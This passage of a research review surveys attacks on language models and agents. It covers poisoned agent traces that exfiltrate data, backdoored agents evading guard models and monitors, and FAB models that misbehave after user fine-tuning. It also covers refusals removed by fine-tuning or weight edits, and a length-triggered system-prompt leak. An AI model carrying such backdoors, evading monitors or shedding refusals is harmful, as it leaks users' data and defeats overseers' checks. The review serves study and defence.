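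Boisvert and colleagues conclude that monitoring an agent's performance would not expose the attack, because the backdoored agents completed far more tasks than the same models had before fine-tuning. A developer who has only the poisoned data would make that comparison. However, models fine-tuned only on clean traces did slightly better than the backdoored ones. The clean 7B model completed 41.7 per cent of the retail tasks, and its three poisoned versions between 35.4 and 39.1 per cent. The clean 3B model completed 36.8 per cent, and its poisoned versions between 29.6 and 34.5 per cent. Chance could explain most of these gaps individually, but all six poisoned models did worse than their clean counterparts, so the backdoor may well have lowered the completion rate by a few percentage points.

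The team then ran four guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, over the training data. None caught more than 8 per cent of the poisoned examples on either benchmark. The one that caught the most also flagged 52 per cent of the harmless τ-Bench data, because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers. Two guards that monitored the agents as they ran lowered the attack success rate on WebArena from 100 per cent to about 94 or 95 per cent, but did not lower it on τ-Bench.

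Harmful transfers are hard for the guards to detect because sending data to a server is normal for an agent. Whether a transfer is harmful depends on what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far, but Boisvert and colleagues argue that these guards evaluate each step largely in isolation.

### A base model that already has the backdoor

To simulate a developer downloading a tampered model, the team fine-tuned already poisoned models again on clean data. On τ-Bench, the attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent after full fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, and at 100 per cent after LoRA training on 500 or 1,000. On WebArena, it stayed at 100 per cent even though the clean data was the original training set with every poisoned example removed, which should have given the developer the best chance of overwriting the backdoor.

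A likely reason is that clean data does not contain the trigger, so nothing in the new training teaches the model to respond to it differently. The secret token in the PlugAE fingerprint survived fine-tuning on computer code for much the same reason. But poison made up half of the τ-Bench data and a quarter of the WebArena data used to train these base models, and the results do not show how long a backdoor planted with less poison would last. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), covered in the later discussion of removal, also studies how further fine-tuning affects a backdoor in a tool-using agent.

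For this route the team tried a defence called Watch the Weights. It compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags any input that activates those directions unusually strongly. It flagged every task in which the backdoor was active, but also 97 per cent of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena tasks, because the examples used to establish normal activity differed from the test tasks.

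General-purpose models gave erratic results as judges. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini detected every backdoored action and raised no false alarms, while the full GPT-5 detected only 29 per cent. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini detected no backdoored actions and flagged 89 per cent of the harmless cases. A developer would therefore have had no way to tell in advance which judge to trust.

### A hostile environment

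Recording human workers is expensive, so developers increasingly have a strong "teacher" model use websites and tools, then fine-tune a cheaper "student" on the traces. An attacker who controls one of those websites can hide instructions in a page that an agent would read but a person would not see, an attack called prompt injection. If the teacher follows them, its trace records an agent reading the hidden text and then sending data to the attacker. The developer then adds that trace to the training set, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the data or the weights.

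In the web experiment, the teacher was Llama 3.1 70B. Other copies of the same model labelled each trace with a plausible goal and discarded traces that made little sense, but 1,242 poisoned examples passed this filter, or 2.3 per cent of about 54,000. In the τ-Bench experiment, the hostile text came from a tool that appeared to keep compliance records.

The students carried out the planted action in 100 per cent of τ-Bench tasks and 91.7 per cent of WebArena tasks. The trigger in this test was the injected text itself, which contained instructions that some models obey without any special training. Boisvert and colleagues found that the same text worked on the student in 17 per cent of τ-Bench tasks and 41 per cent of WebArena tasks before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning added a little over half of the final WebArena rate. Some of that increase could come from ordinary training rather than the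 poisoned traces, because the student completed fewer than 1 per cent of the web tasks before fine-tuning and may have been unable to follow the injected instructions reliably. A student trained on clean traces would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment shows that a hostile website can make a student much more likely to obey one particular injection, but not that it can plant a trigger that looks innocent.

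Because the injected instructions remain in the trace, a filter can detect them. One of the four guard models, AprielGuard, caught 69 per cent of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues point out that the remaining examples, fewer than 400, would still exceed the 225 that had an effect in the poisoned-trace experiment. But that attack only began to work at 225, and its trigger text was different. Their argument is stronger for τ-Bench, where the best guard caught 21 per cent and would have left about 158 poisoned traces, well above the 100 that had been enough before. Li and colleagues' review says that mainstream safety tools let through every poisoned sample in this study, which does not match these figures.

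All the agents in the study learned by imitating traces. Developers now often add reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing its task. Boisvert and colleagues did not test this step, but they expect the backdoor to remain, because an agent that leaks data and still completes the task earns the full reward.

### A model that changes when the user trains it

In each of these attacks, the planted behaviour is present in the finished model, and anyone who supplies the trigger can see it. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) describe a method they call FAB ("finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors"), which produces a model with no such trigger. The model behaves well when downloaded and misbehaves only after the user has fine-tuned it on harmless data.

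In FAB, the publisher repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning while training the model. The publisher adjusts the weights so that the model both behaves normally when published and shows the planted behaviour after fine-tuning, whereas ordinary training considers only how the model behaves before a user fine-tunes it. The published weights end up close to weights that produce the planted behaviour, and the user's fine-tuning moves them the rest of the way. The publisher does not know what data the user will choose, so the simulation uses other data.

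Gloaguen and colleagues planted three behaviours in small models. One model named a fast-food brand in its answers to unrelated questions, another complied with harmful requests, and a third refused ordinary requests with flimsy excuses. They then fine-tuned each model on public datasets, as a user might. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour and, in brackets, the percentage for an unaltered model after the same fine-tuning.

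| Behaviour and model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After maths | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.1 (0.1) | 11.3 (0.0) | 27.5 (0.0) | 48.3 (0.0) |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) | 47.2 (0.0) | 65.3 (0.0) | 43.8 (0.0) |
| Jailbreak, Llama 3.2 1B | 14.2 (13.9) | 51.5 (10.6) | 82.8 (32.6) | 93.0 (19.8) | 73.6 (8.8) |
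| Jailbreak, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1 (4.4) | 55.5 (11.0) | 89.9 (42.7) | 94.7 (24.2) | 92.1 (22.5) |
| Needless refusal, Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8 (2.8) | 2.0 (4.0) | 0.7 (0.4) | 25.2 (3.1) | not tested |
| Needless refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6 (2.6) | 6.0 (5.6) | 8.7 (0.5) | 21.7 (6.3) | not tested |

In the jailbreak attack, the downloaded 3B model would have scored slightly better than Meta's original on a safety test, but after training on maths problems it complied with 95 per cent of harmful requests. Some loss of refusals is normal after such training, as the bracketed figures show, so a user who noticed the change might not suspect an attack.

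Advertising and needless refusals did not appear after training on general instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that such data teaches a model to answer everyday questions normally, which counteracts both behaviours. Maths and medical data give a model little training in this, so they do less to suppress the planted behaviour. A user who tested the model only on the new task could easily miss it.

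The user's training method strongly affected how often the attack worked. For the advertising attack on the 1B model, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning five times under each of several set-ups. With the standard set-up, the brand appeared in 44 per cent of answers after medical training, 26 per cent after maths and 13 per cent after code. With LoRA, these figures fell to 8.8, 3.6 and 0.2 per cent. Raising or lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, kept every figure below 5 per cent. Using either of two other algorithms for updating the weights kept every figure below 6 per cent. Training five times as long weakened the behaviour, but the brand still appeared in 31 per cent of answers after medical training.

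Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to the user's choices. Their results support this for the length of training, but not for the learning rate or for LoRA, a very common way to fine-tune a model. They also argue that an attacker does not need every user to activate the behaviour, because if thousands of people fine-tune a popular model, success with a small fraction of them still does harm. They tested these variations only on advertising, so it is unclear whether the jailbreak, which was much stronger under the standard set-up, would hold up better.

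The altered models performed somewhat worse than the originals. The 3B jailbreak model scored 56 per cent on a maths benchmark and 43 per cent on a programming benchmark, while Meta's version scored 69 and 57 per cent, a difference that anyone comparing the two would notice. But an attacker can give people a reason to download the altered copy. In a separate experiment, the researchers made a model that was better than its base at Galician, which most models handle poorly, and that still began advertising after fine-tuning.

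With fairly little effort, users can expose FAB before any fine-tuning by disturbing the published weights in other ways, because the behaviour lies close to those weights in many directions. When the researchers quantized the 1B advertising model to 4 bits, the brand appeared in 92 per cent of its answers, although quantizing to 8 bits had no effect. Adding random noise to the weights also exposed the behaviour. If the volunteer group in the earlier imaginary chain had published a 4-bit copy, its users would have seen the advertising immediately. Other attackers use quantization as the intended trigger, and *AGENTQ* (2026) applies that idea to agents.

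Comparing a model's weights with the official ones would expose SOS, but it is less useful against FAB and the agent backdoors, which come from training that can change weights throughout the model, as benign fine-tuning does. The comparison would show that someone had trained the model, which the publisher may have openly stated, but not what the training had taught it. Testing an agent's answers is also not enough, because the agent can leak data while giving the customer a correct answer. Company demonstrations on coding agents, discussed later, involve harmful actions of this kind.

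### How far the results carry over

Boisvert et al. and Gloaguen et al. each tested their own attack on a few models. For their May 2026 review, Li et al. reran several older attacks under one set of conditions, but not these two. They used the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, including versions trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some attacks that had looked strong in the original papers barely worked, and others worked almost perfectly.

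BadEdit, the method used for the direct weight edits mentioned earlier, had been close to perfect on GPT-2, but in six new tests its success rate ranged from zero to 40 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect of a small edit fades as it passes through the many layers of a newer model. Several of the tests were poor, however, because the models could barely do the tasks. The 3B Llama model classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly half the time, which is no better than chance, and both Llama models were only slightly better than chance at sorting news into four categories. Only Qwen3 did both tasks reasonably well, with 82 per cent correct on the reviews and 52 per cent on the news. BadEdit succeeded on Qwen3 11 per cent of the time on the reviews and never on the news, so the evidence for a real weakening comes mainly from one model.

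The failure of backdoors to transfer between languages, mentioned earlier, also needs careful interpretation. Li and colleagues poisoned English or Chinese data and saw no transfer in any of 24 combinations, but the planted phrase rarely appeared even in English answers. In the 3B Llama model, it appeared in at most 1 per cent of them, which left almost nothing to transfer. The Chinese poisoning worked better and still did not transfer, so that result is more informative.

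Of the attacks that Li and colleagues reran, BadAgent, an earlier attack on agents through poisoned traces, is the closest to *Malice in Agentland*. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download malicious software. The original researchers had used LoRA on larger models, but it failed to plant the backdoor in the smaller models used in the rerun, so Li and colleagues switched to full fine-tuning. The results varied widely.

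| Model | Half the data poisoned: with trigger | Half the data poisoned: without trigger | One sixth poisoned: with trigger | One sixth poisoned: without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-trained | 100 | 85 | 70 | 35 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-trained | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0 |

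With half the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 100 per cent in all five models. In four of them, though, the malicious action also appeared in most or all of the ordinary tests, so an owner would discover it almost at once. At the lower poisoning rate, only the 1B model had a backdoor that was both reliable and hidden. The training sets were so small that this rate amounted to 31 poisoned examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, so the weak results may reflect the number of examples as much as the models.

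Other attacks carried over well. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, a backdoor triggered by a topic made the models insert a planted line of code in 64 to 72 per cent of answers on that topic and in no more than 1.5 per cent of answers on comparable topics. A companion attack meant to make answers about a politician negative made them more positive, possibly because the newer model that wrote the poisoned examples had written them differently. Merging a malicious LoRA adapter with a useful one reduced the instruction-trained Qwen3 model's refusal rate from about 98 per cent to about 10 per cent and barely changed its score on ordinary questions. EmbedX, which relies on trained embeddings as SOS does, succeeded every time on all three base models, though only in classification tasks.

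Li and colleagues found no steady relationship between model size and vulnerability among models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, but that range may be too narrow to reveal one. In *Malice in Agentland*, the large jump in vulnerability came between 3 and 7 billion, and the researchers who first reported transfer between languages also found larger models more susceptible. A failed attack on a small model is therefore weak evidence that a larger one would resist it. It is unclear whether larger models would be more or less vulnerable to FAB, because the method needs more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning and Gloaguen and colleagues did not test it above 3 billion parameters.

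## Refusals removed by fine-tuning

The SOS jailbreak worked only when the trained token was in the input. Ordinary fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals altogether.

Two papers from October 2023 showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tested it on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 gave 80 per cent of the answers its highest harmfulness rating, compared with 0.3 per cent before training. Training on Alpaca's harmless instructions instead raised the figure from 0.3 to 16 per cent, so a company could weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model with LoRA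 on one graphics processor for less than $200. This reduced its refusals from 744 to 5 on a set of 783 harmful questions, while its scores on two general benchmarks each rose by about a point.

### Six models altered in two ways

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) examined what models can do once their refusals are gone. Halloran, who works at the US defence contractor Leidos, altered three general-purpose open-weight models and their three reasoning counterparts, all with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

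The first alteration was jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmless text mixed with a small share of harmful examples. The second was an edit to the weights that needs no training. Earlier research had found that the numbers a chat model computes internally shift in a characteristic direction when it is about to refuse, and the edit prevents that shift.

Halloran measured refusals on 323 harmful requests and general ability on seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns give the average fall relative to the original model.

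| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, fine-tuned | Refusals, weight edit | Fall in ability, fine-tuned | Fall in ability, weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2 | 34.8 | 70.6 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, reasoning | 45.4 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
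| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 14B, reasoning | 39.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

Three of the six models lost more refusals to one method, and the other three lost more to the other. The two DeepSeek models refused fewer than half of the requests before anyone altered them, so there were fewer refusals to remove.

Fine-tuning damaged general ability much more than the weight edit did, especially instruction following. Llama 3.1's score on the instruction-following benchmark fell from 79.9 to 30.9 per cent after fine-tuning, but was 80.3 per cent after the edit. Halloran writes that fine-tuning did more damage in every model, but the Qwen3 reasoning model lost more from the edit.

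These losses may reflect one training recipe more than fine-tuning in general. The harmless part of the data was a text-completion task based on books, which gives a model no practice in following instructions. Halloran did not train a comparison model on that part alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the harmless data from the effect of the harmful examples. The 70B model that Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned showed no such decline.

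### Willingness and ability

A model that has stopped refusing may still give a bad answer. Halloran therefore sent each model 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers would help. To test truthfulness, Halloran had the models summarise transcripts of council meetings, and GPT-4o checked the summaries against the transcripts. The results, again in per cent, were as follows.

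| Model | Cyberattack help, original | Cyberattack help, fine-tuned | Cyberattack help, weight edit | False summaries, original | False summaries, fine-tuned | False summaries, weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 34.0 | 67.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 54.7 | 96.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.0 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 30.7 | 78.0 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 80.5 | 60.1 | 81.9 | 38.7 | 69.3 | 37.3 |
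| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, reasoning | 92.7 | 88.1 | 94.7 | 25.3 | 91.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 14B, reasoning | 59.0 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 22.7 | 50.7 | 26.7 |

The unaltered Llama 3.1 refused 98 per cent of the general harmful requests, but GPT-4o rated its answers to 98 per cent of the cyberattack requests as helpful, so removing its refusals could hardly raise that score. The weight edit raised the cyberattack score by more than 20 points in two models and by 0.5 to 3.3 points in the other four. Nobody tried the attacks, so the scores show only how helpful GPT-4o rated the text.

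Fine-tuning made the summaries much less reliable. Nearly all the summaries by the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 contained something the transcript did not support. On TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, error rates rose in all 12 altered models, by an average of 8.9 points after fine-tuning and 3.6 after the weight edit.

Halloran also had the models write prompts to jailbreak two other models, with 200 harmful goals and up to 20 attempts at each. The weight edit raised the success rate in all 12 pairings of attacker and target, by 3 to 29 percentage points. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all 12 pairings. Fine-tuning lowered the rate in six pairings and raised it in the other six, including the largest increase in the test, from 37 to 78 per cent. The exact rates may be inaccurate because a small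 Llama model scored every attempt and was also one of the two targets.

Halloran concludes that the weight edit is the more dangerous method. The results support this for most of these models, but not for the Qwen3 reasoning model, which still refused 71 per cent of harmful requests after the edit.

Halloran then trained the edited models on 243,000 ordinary instruction examples. This restored some refusals in every model and made the models worse at writing jailbreak prompts. The average fall in their success rate is given as 37.5 per cent in the paper's introduction but 45.3 per cent in its results section. Help with cyberattacks fell in half of the models and rose in the other half. Such training might help a deployer who had unknowingly downloaded an altered copy, but someone who removed the refusals on purpose would have no reason to use it.

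Ordinary instruction data restored refusals in the edited models, even though Qi and colleagues found that such data weakened them. This may be because the edited models had fewer refusals to lose, or because the example answers, which other language models had generated, included some refusals. Halloran did not test either explanation.

### A thousand harmless samples

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, showed that an attack on refusals does not need harmful training data. They fine-tuned 13 open-weight models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on 1,000 specially prepared harmless samples. They fine-tuned three commercial models on a full dataset of about 52,000 samples, so the 1,000 in the title applies only to the open-weight models.

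Safety scores, the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge labelled safe, fell in all 16 models. The paper gives the average fall as about 50 per cent in one place and over 60 per cent in another. For the six open models it compares in most detail, the fall averages 52 percentage points across three tests.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary samples from the same dataset. The safety scores on one of the three tests, AdvBench, were:

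| Model | Original | After ordinary samples | After prepared samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100.0 | 96.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 99.2 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4 | 88.5 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.8 | 78.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100.0 | 76.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 67.3 | 46.5 |

Guo and colleagues say that plain fine-tuning cannot explain the loss of safety. This is clearly true of the small models, but in the two largest, ordinary samples alone produced more than half of the loss. On another test, Qwen2 7B became less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary samples (36 per cent) than on the prepared ones (48 per cent).

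Removing refusals also made some models less capable. On a test of writing database queries, the Gemma 2 models kept most of their ability, while gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, lost much of it. Losses were greater in mathematical reasoning. An answer that the judge labelled unsafe could therefore also be wrong or useless.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Guo and colleagues attribute their result to the way refusals begin. Safety-trained models open most refusals with one of a few stock phrases, such as an apology. The researchers think the models have partly memorised these phrases and rely less than one might hope on working out what is wrong with a request. A small amount of training can then disrupt the memorised phrases, even if the training data contains nothing harmful.

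Some evidence supports this explanation. When the researchers compared models before and after safety training, the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. But they found the same pattern in answers to harmless questions, so it may be a general effect of this kind of training. They also offer a mathematical argument, which assumes that refusal is a separable part of the model's internal state. This argument shows that their explanation is coherent, but evidence that it is correct has to come from the experiments.

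Memorised openings do not easily explain why ordinary samples did so much damage to the larger models. Qi and colleagues had suggested two other causes of such losses. Fine-tuning may make a model forget some of its safety training, as neural networks often forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones. Alternatively, training a model to be as helpful as possible may make it less likely to refuse, because the two aims conflict.

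Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, looked for signs of forgetting inside a model. They safety-trained Llama 2 7B themselves, then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, mixing in varying amounts of harmful data. As the harmful share rose, the model gave more harmful answers and became worse at reproducing the safe answers it had learned, and its internal representations of the safety examples drifted further from their original positions. This is consistent with forgetting, but it doesn't establish which of the three changes causes the others. A version without safety training also drifted, though less.

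Halloran's weight edit provides more direct evidence about the cause, because refusals fall when it interferes with one internal direction. That direction cannot be the whole mechanism, given how often the Qwen3 reasoning model continued to refuse. The explanations are also compatible, since a memorised opening is part of the model's output, drift and a refusal direction are internal to the model, and fine-tuning could affect all three.

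### General and triggered loss

A safety test detects a general loss of refusals but can miss a loss that depends on a trigger. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-3.5, a closed model that customers could fine-tune. The following figures are percentages of answers that received the highest harmfulness rating.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Ordinary harmful requests | Same requests with the trigger |
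|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on harmful examples | 91.8 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned with a backdoor | 4.2 | 63.3 |

Without the trigger, the backdoored version looked almost as safe as the original. Even with the trigger, it complied less often than the openly altered one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards themselves. But they can use a model whose safeguards someone else has removed, and many such models are already online.

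The loss of refusals in Halloran's fine-tuned models may be partly general and partly triggered by phrasing typical of jailbreak prompts. The harmful training examples contained such phrasing, but Halloran does not say whether the test requests did too. The results may therefore overstate the models' compliance with harmful requests that lack this phrasing, or understate their compliance with requests that contain it.

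### Developers' worst-case tests

If users can remove a model's refusals, testing only the released version does not show what an attacker could do with it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers therefore simulated an attacker with technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained the model to stop refusing, and refusals fell to nearly zero while its general abilities held up. To test ability separately, they also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

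The alteration made a large difference on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline. The altered version remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training for that purpose. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1.

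The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the model.

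The test may have overestimated the risk in some ways and underestimated it in others. The researchers did not give competing open models the same training, so gpt-oss probably looked further ahead of them than it was. But they acknowledge that their training data covered only some of the relevant skills and that their tools were fairly simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. The results also apply only to a model from 2025, and stronger open models have appeared since.

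*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar study, carried out that year by the US company Thinking Machines Lab on its Inkling models. The company fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities, ran internal evaluations and had four outside organisations test them. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

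Both companies relied heavily on comparisons with models that people could already download. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is available. But as Wallace and colleagues warn, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, argues for more cautious thresholds before an open release, since the developer cannot monitor or restrict the model afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

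### How long safeguards last

Accidental loss of refusals is easier to address than deliberate removal, because the person doing the fine-tuning wants to keep the refusals. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. After GPT-3.5 was trained on Alpaca alone, 31.8 per cent of its answers to harmful requests received the highest harmfulness rating. Adding 500 safety examples reduced this to 19.7 per cent, still well above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples brought no further improvement.

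An attacker would leave such examples out, so some researchers try to build resistance into the model before release. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning can fail against simpler methods.

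Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model's original training data looks more promising. The Singapore document cites a 2025 experiment in which developers filtered out text about biological hazards. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing material through fine-tuning as models protected by later training.

OpenAI had less success. It filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet with refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. This suggests that modest reductions achieve little. It does not contradict the 2025 result, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing the dangerous parts, and gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in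 other ways.

Filtering also works only where harm depends on specialised knowledge. As Lermen and colleagues note, it does not solve the problem of abilities with both good and bad uses. For example, a developer cannot filter out the ability to write a fraudulent letter from a bank without making the model much less useful, because writing a genuine one takes the same skill.

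## MetaBackdoor: system prompts leaked when the input grows long

In May 2026, Wen, Russinovich, Paverd, Sakuma and Salem, from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, described an attack called MetaBackdoor. The attacker supplies poisoned training examples that teach the model to misbehave when its input reaches a certain length, whatever the input is about. Unlike the prompt theft in SOS, this attack doesn't require the attacker to alter the model's file or anyone to type a particular token. The researchers used it to make a model output system prompts that were not in its training data.

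Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, had already planted a backdoor whose trigger, like input length, lies outside the text. It activates when a conversation reaches a chosen number of turns. Wen and colleagues went further by testing prompt theft and trying to identify which signal inside the model sets off the behaviour.

### How a model registers length

Almost all current language models are transformers, which rely on a calculation called attention. The model compares each token with others in the input and draws information from those that match it best. The comparison ignores order, so on its own it would treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same collection of words. Developers therefore usually add information about each token's position.

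A common method is rotary encoding, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes. The model splits the lists of numbers it is about to compare into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose q and k are the arrows for tokens at positions m and n, θ is the angle per position, and R(a) means a turn through the angle a. The comparison then gives

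R(mθ)q · R(nθ)k = q · R((n − m)θ)k

The positions cancel out, leaving only the distance between them, n − m. If θ is 0.01 radians, the rotations of tokens at positions 1 and 90 differ by 0.89 radians, and they still differ by 0.89 if both tokens move 40 places along. Different pairs of numbers use different values of θ, so some respond mainly to short distances and others to long ones.

When a model begins replying to a 90-token input, the last input token is 89 positions from the first, and the attention calculation reflects that distance. Input length therefore affects the model's internal activations, even if nobody intended this.

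Wen and colleagues write that transformers necessarily encode position. Transformers do need positional information, but they don't always need a special mechanism to supply it. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no positional encoding. The largest scored 13.10 on a measure of prediction error, barely worse than the 13.05 of a similar model with learned position embeddings. They attribute this to each token drawing only on the tokens before it, which lets the model in effect count them. Models that read text in both directions cannot do this, and their error rose from about 4 to 147 without positional encoding. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found that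 neighbouring tokens have more similar representations than distant ones inside these models, which is another possible source of positional information. Removing the explicit encoding would therefore probably not rule out length as a trigger.

Models also represent how much they have written. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found a strong signal of this in the second layer, and scaling a few of the values that carry it changed the length of the output without making it less informative. The paper studied output length, not input length, but it suggests that a model can represent length partly separately from meaning.

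To tie a behaviour to input length, the attacker pairs inputs of the chosen length with the unwanted output and other inputs with normal answers. Length is the only consistent difference between the two groups, so any general rule that fits both must depend on it.

### Classification tests

The researchers began with tasks that are easy to score. In the main task, a model sorted news articles from the AG News dataset into four categories, and the backdoor made it put every article of the trigger length into the same category. The trigger was an exact length, a range of lengths, or any length at or above a threshold. They tested the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, and Phi-4-mini.

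Attack success was above 96 per cent for every model and every kind of trigger. Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini scored 100 per cent throughout, while Gemma scored 96.88 per cent when the trigger was an exact length and 99.49 per cent when it was a length threshold. An unaltered Gemma already put 25 per cent of the exact-length articles in the target category, presumably because many of them belonged there, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 72 of the 96.88 percentage points.

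Some of these figures probably come from very few articles. Gemma's results with an exact length, including those from variations on the main test, are nearly all multiples of 1/32, such as 96.88 per cent (31 out of 32) and 25 per cent (8 out of 32). If the test set had 32 articles, even a perfect score could still come from a true rate of about 90 per cent. The threshold results are consistent with a larger set of 196 articles and are more reliable.

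The attack also worked on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and on two other tasks. It succeeded 99.56 per cent of the time on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and 99.92 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Clean accuracy hardly changed on AG News or MNLI. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma, for example, went from 91.68 to 91.01 per cent on AG News with the exact-length trigger. On MMLU, clean accuracy fell by about 5.6 points, which an owner with a clean model for comparison might well notice. Training with LoRA planted the backdoor as reliably as full fine-tuning and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points.

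Clean accuracy here covers only inputs that do not meet the length condition. That makes little difference when the trigger is a rare word, but ordinary inputs can easily meet a length condition. Suppose a tenth of the articles in an owner's test were above the threshold, and the model put all of them in a category to which only a quarter belonged. In the formula given earlier for a benchmark score, q would be 0.1, and the result would be

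0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 25% ≈ 84%

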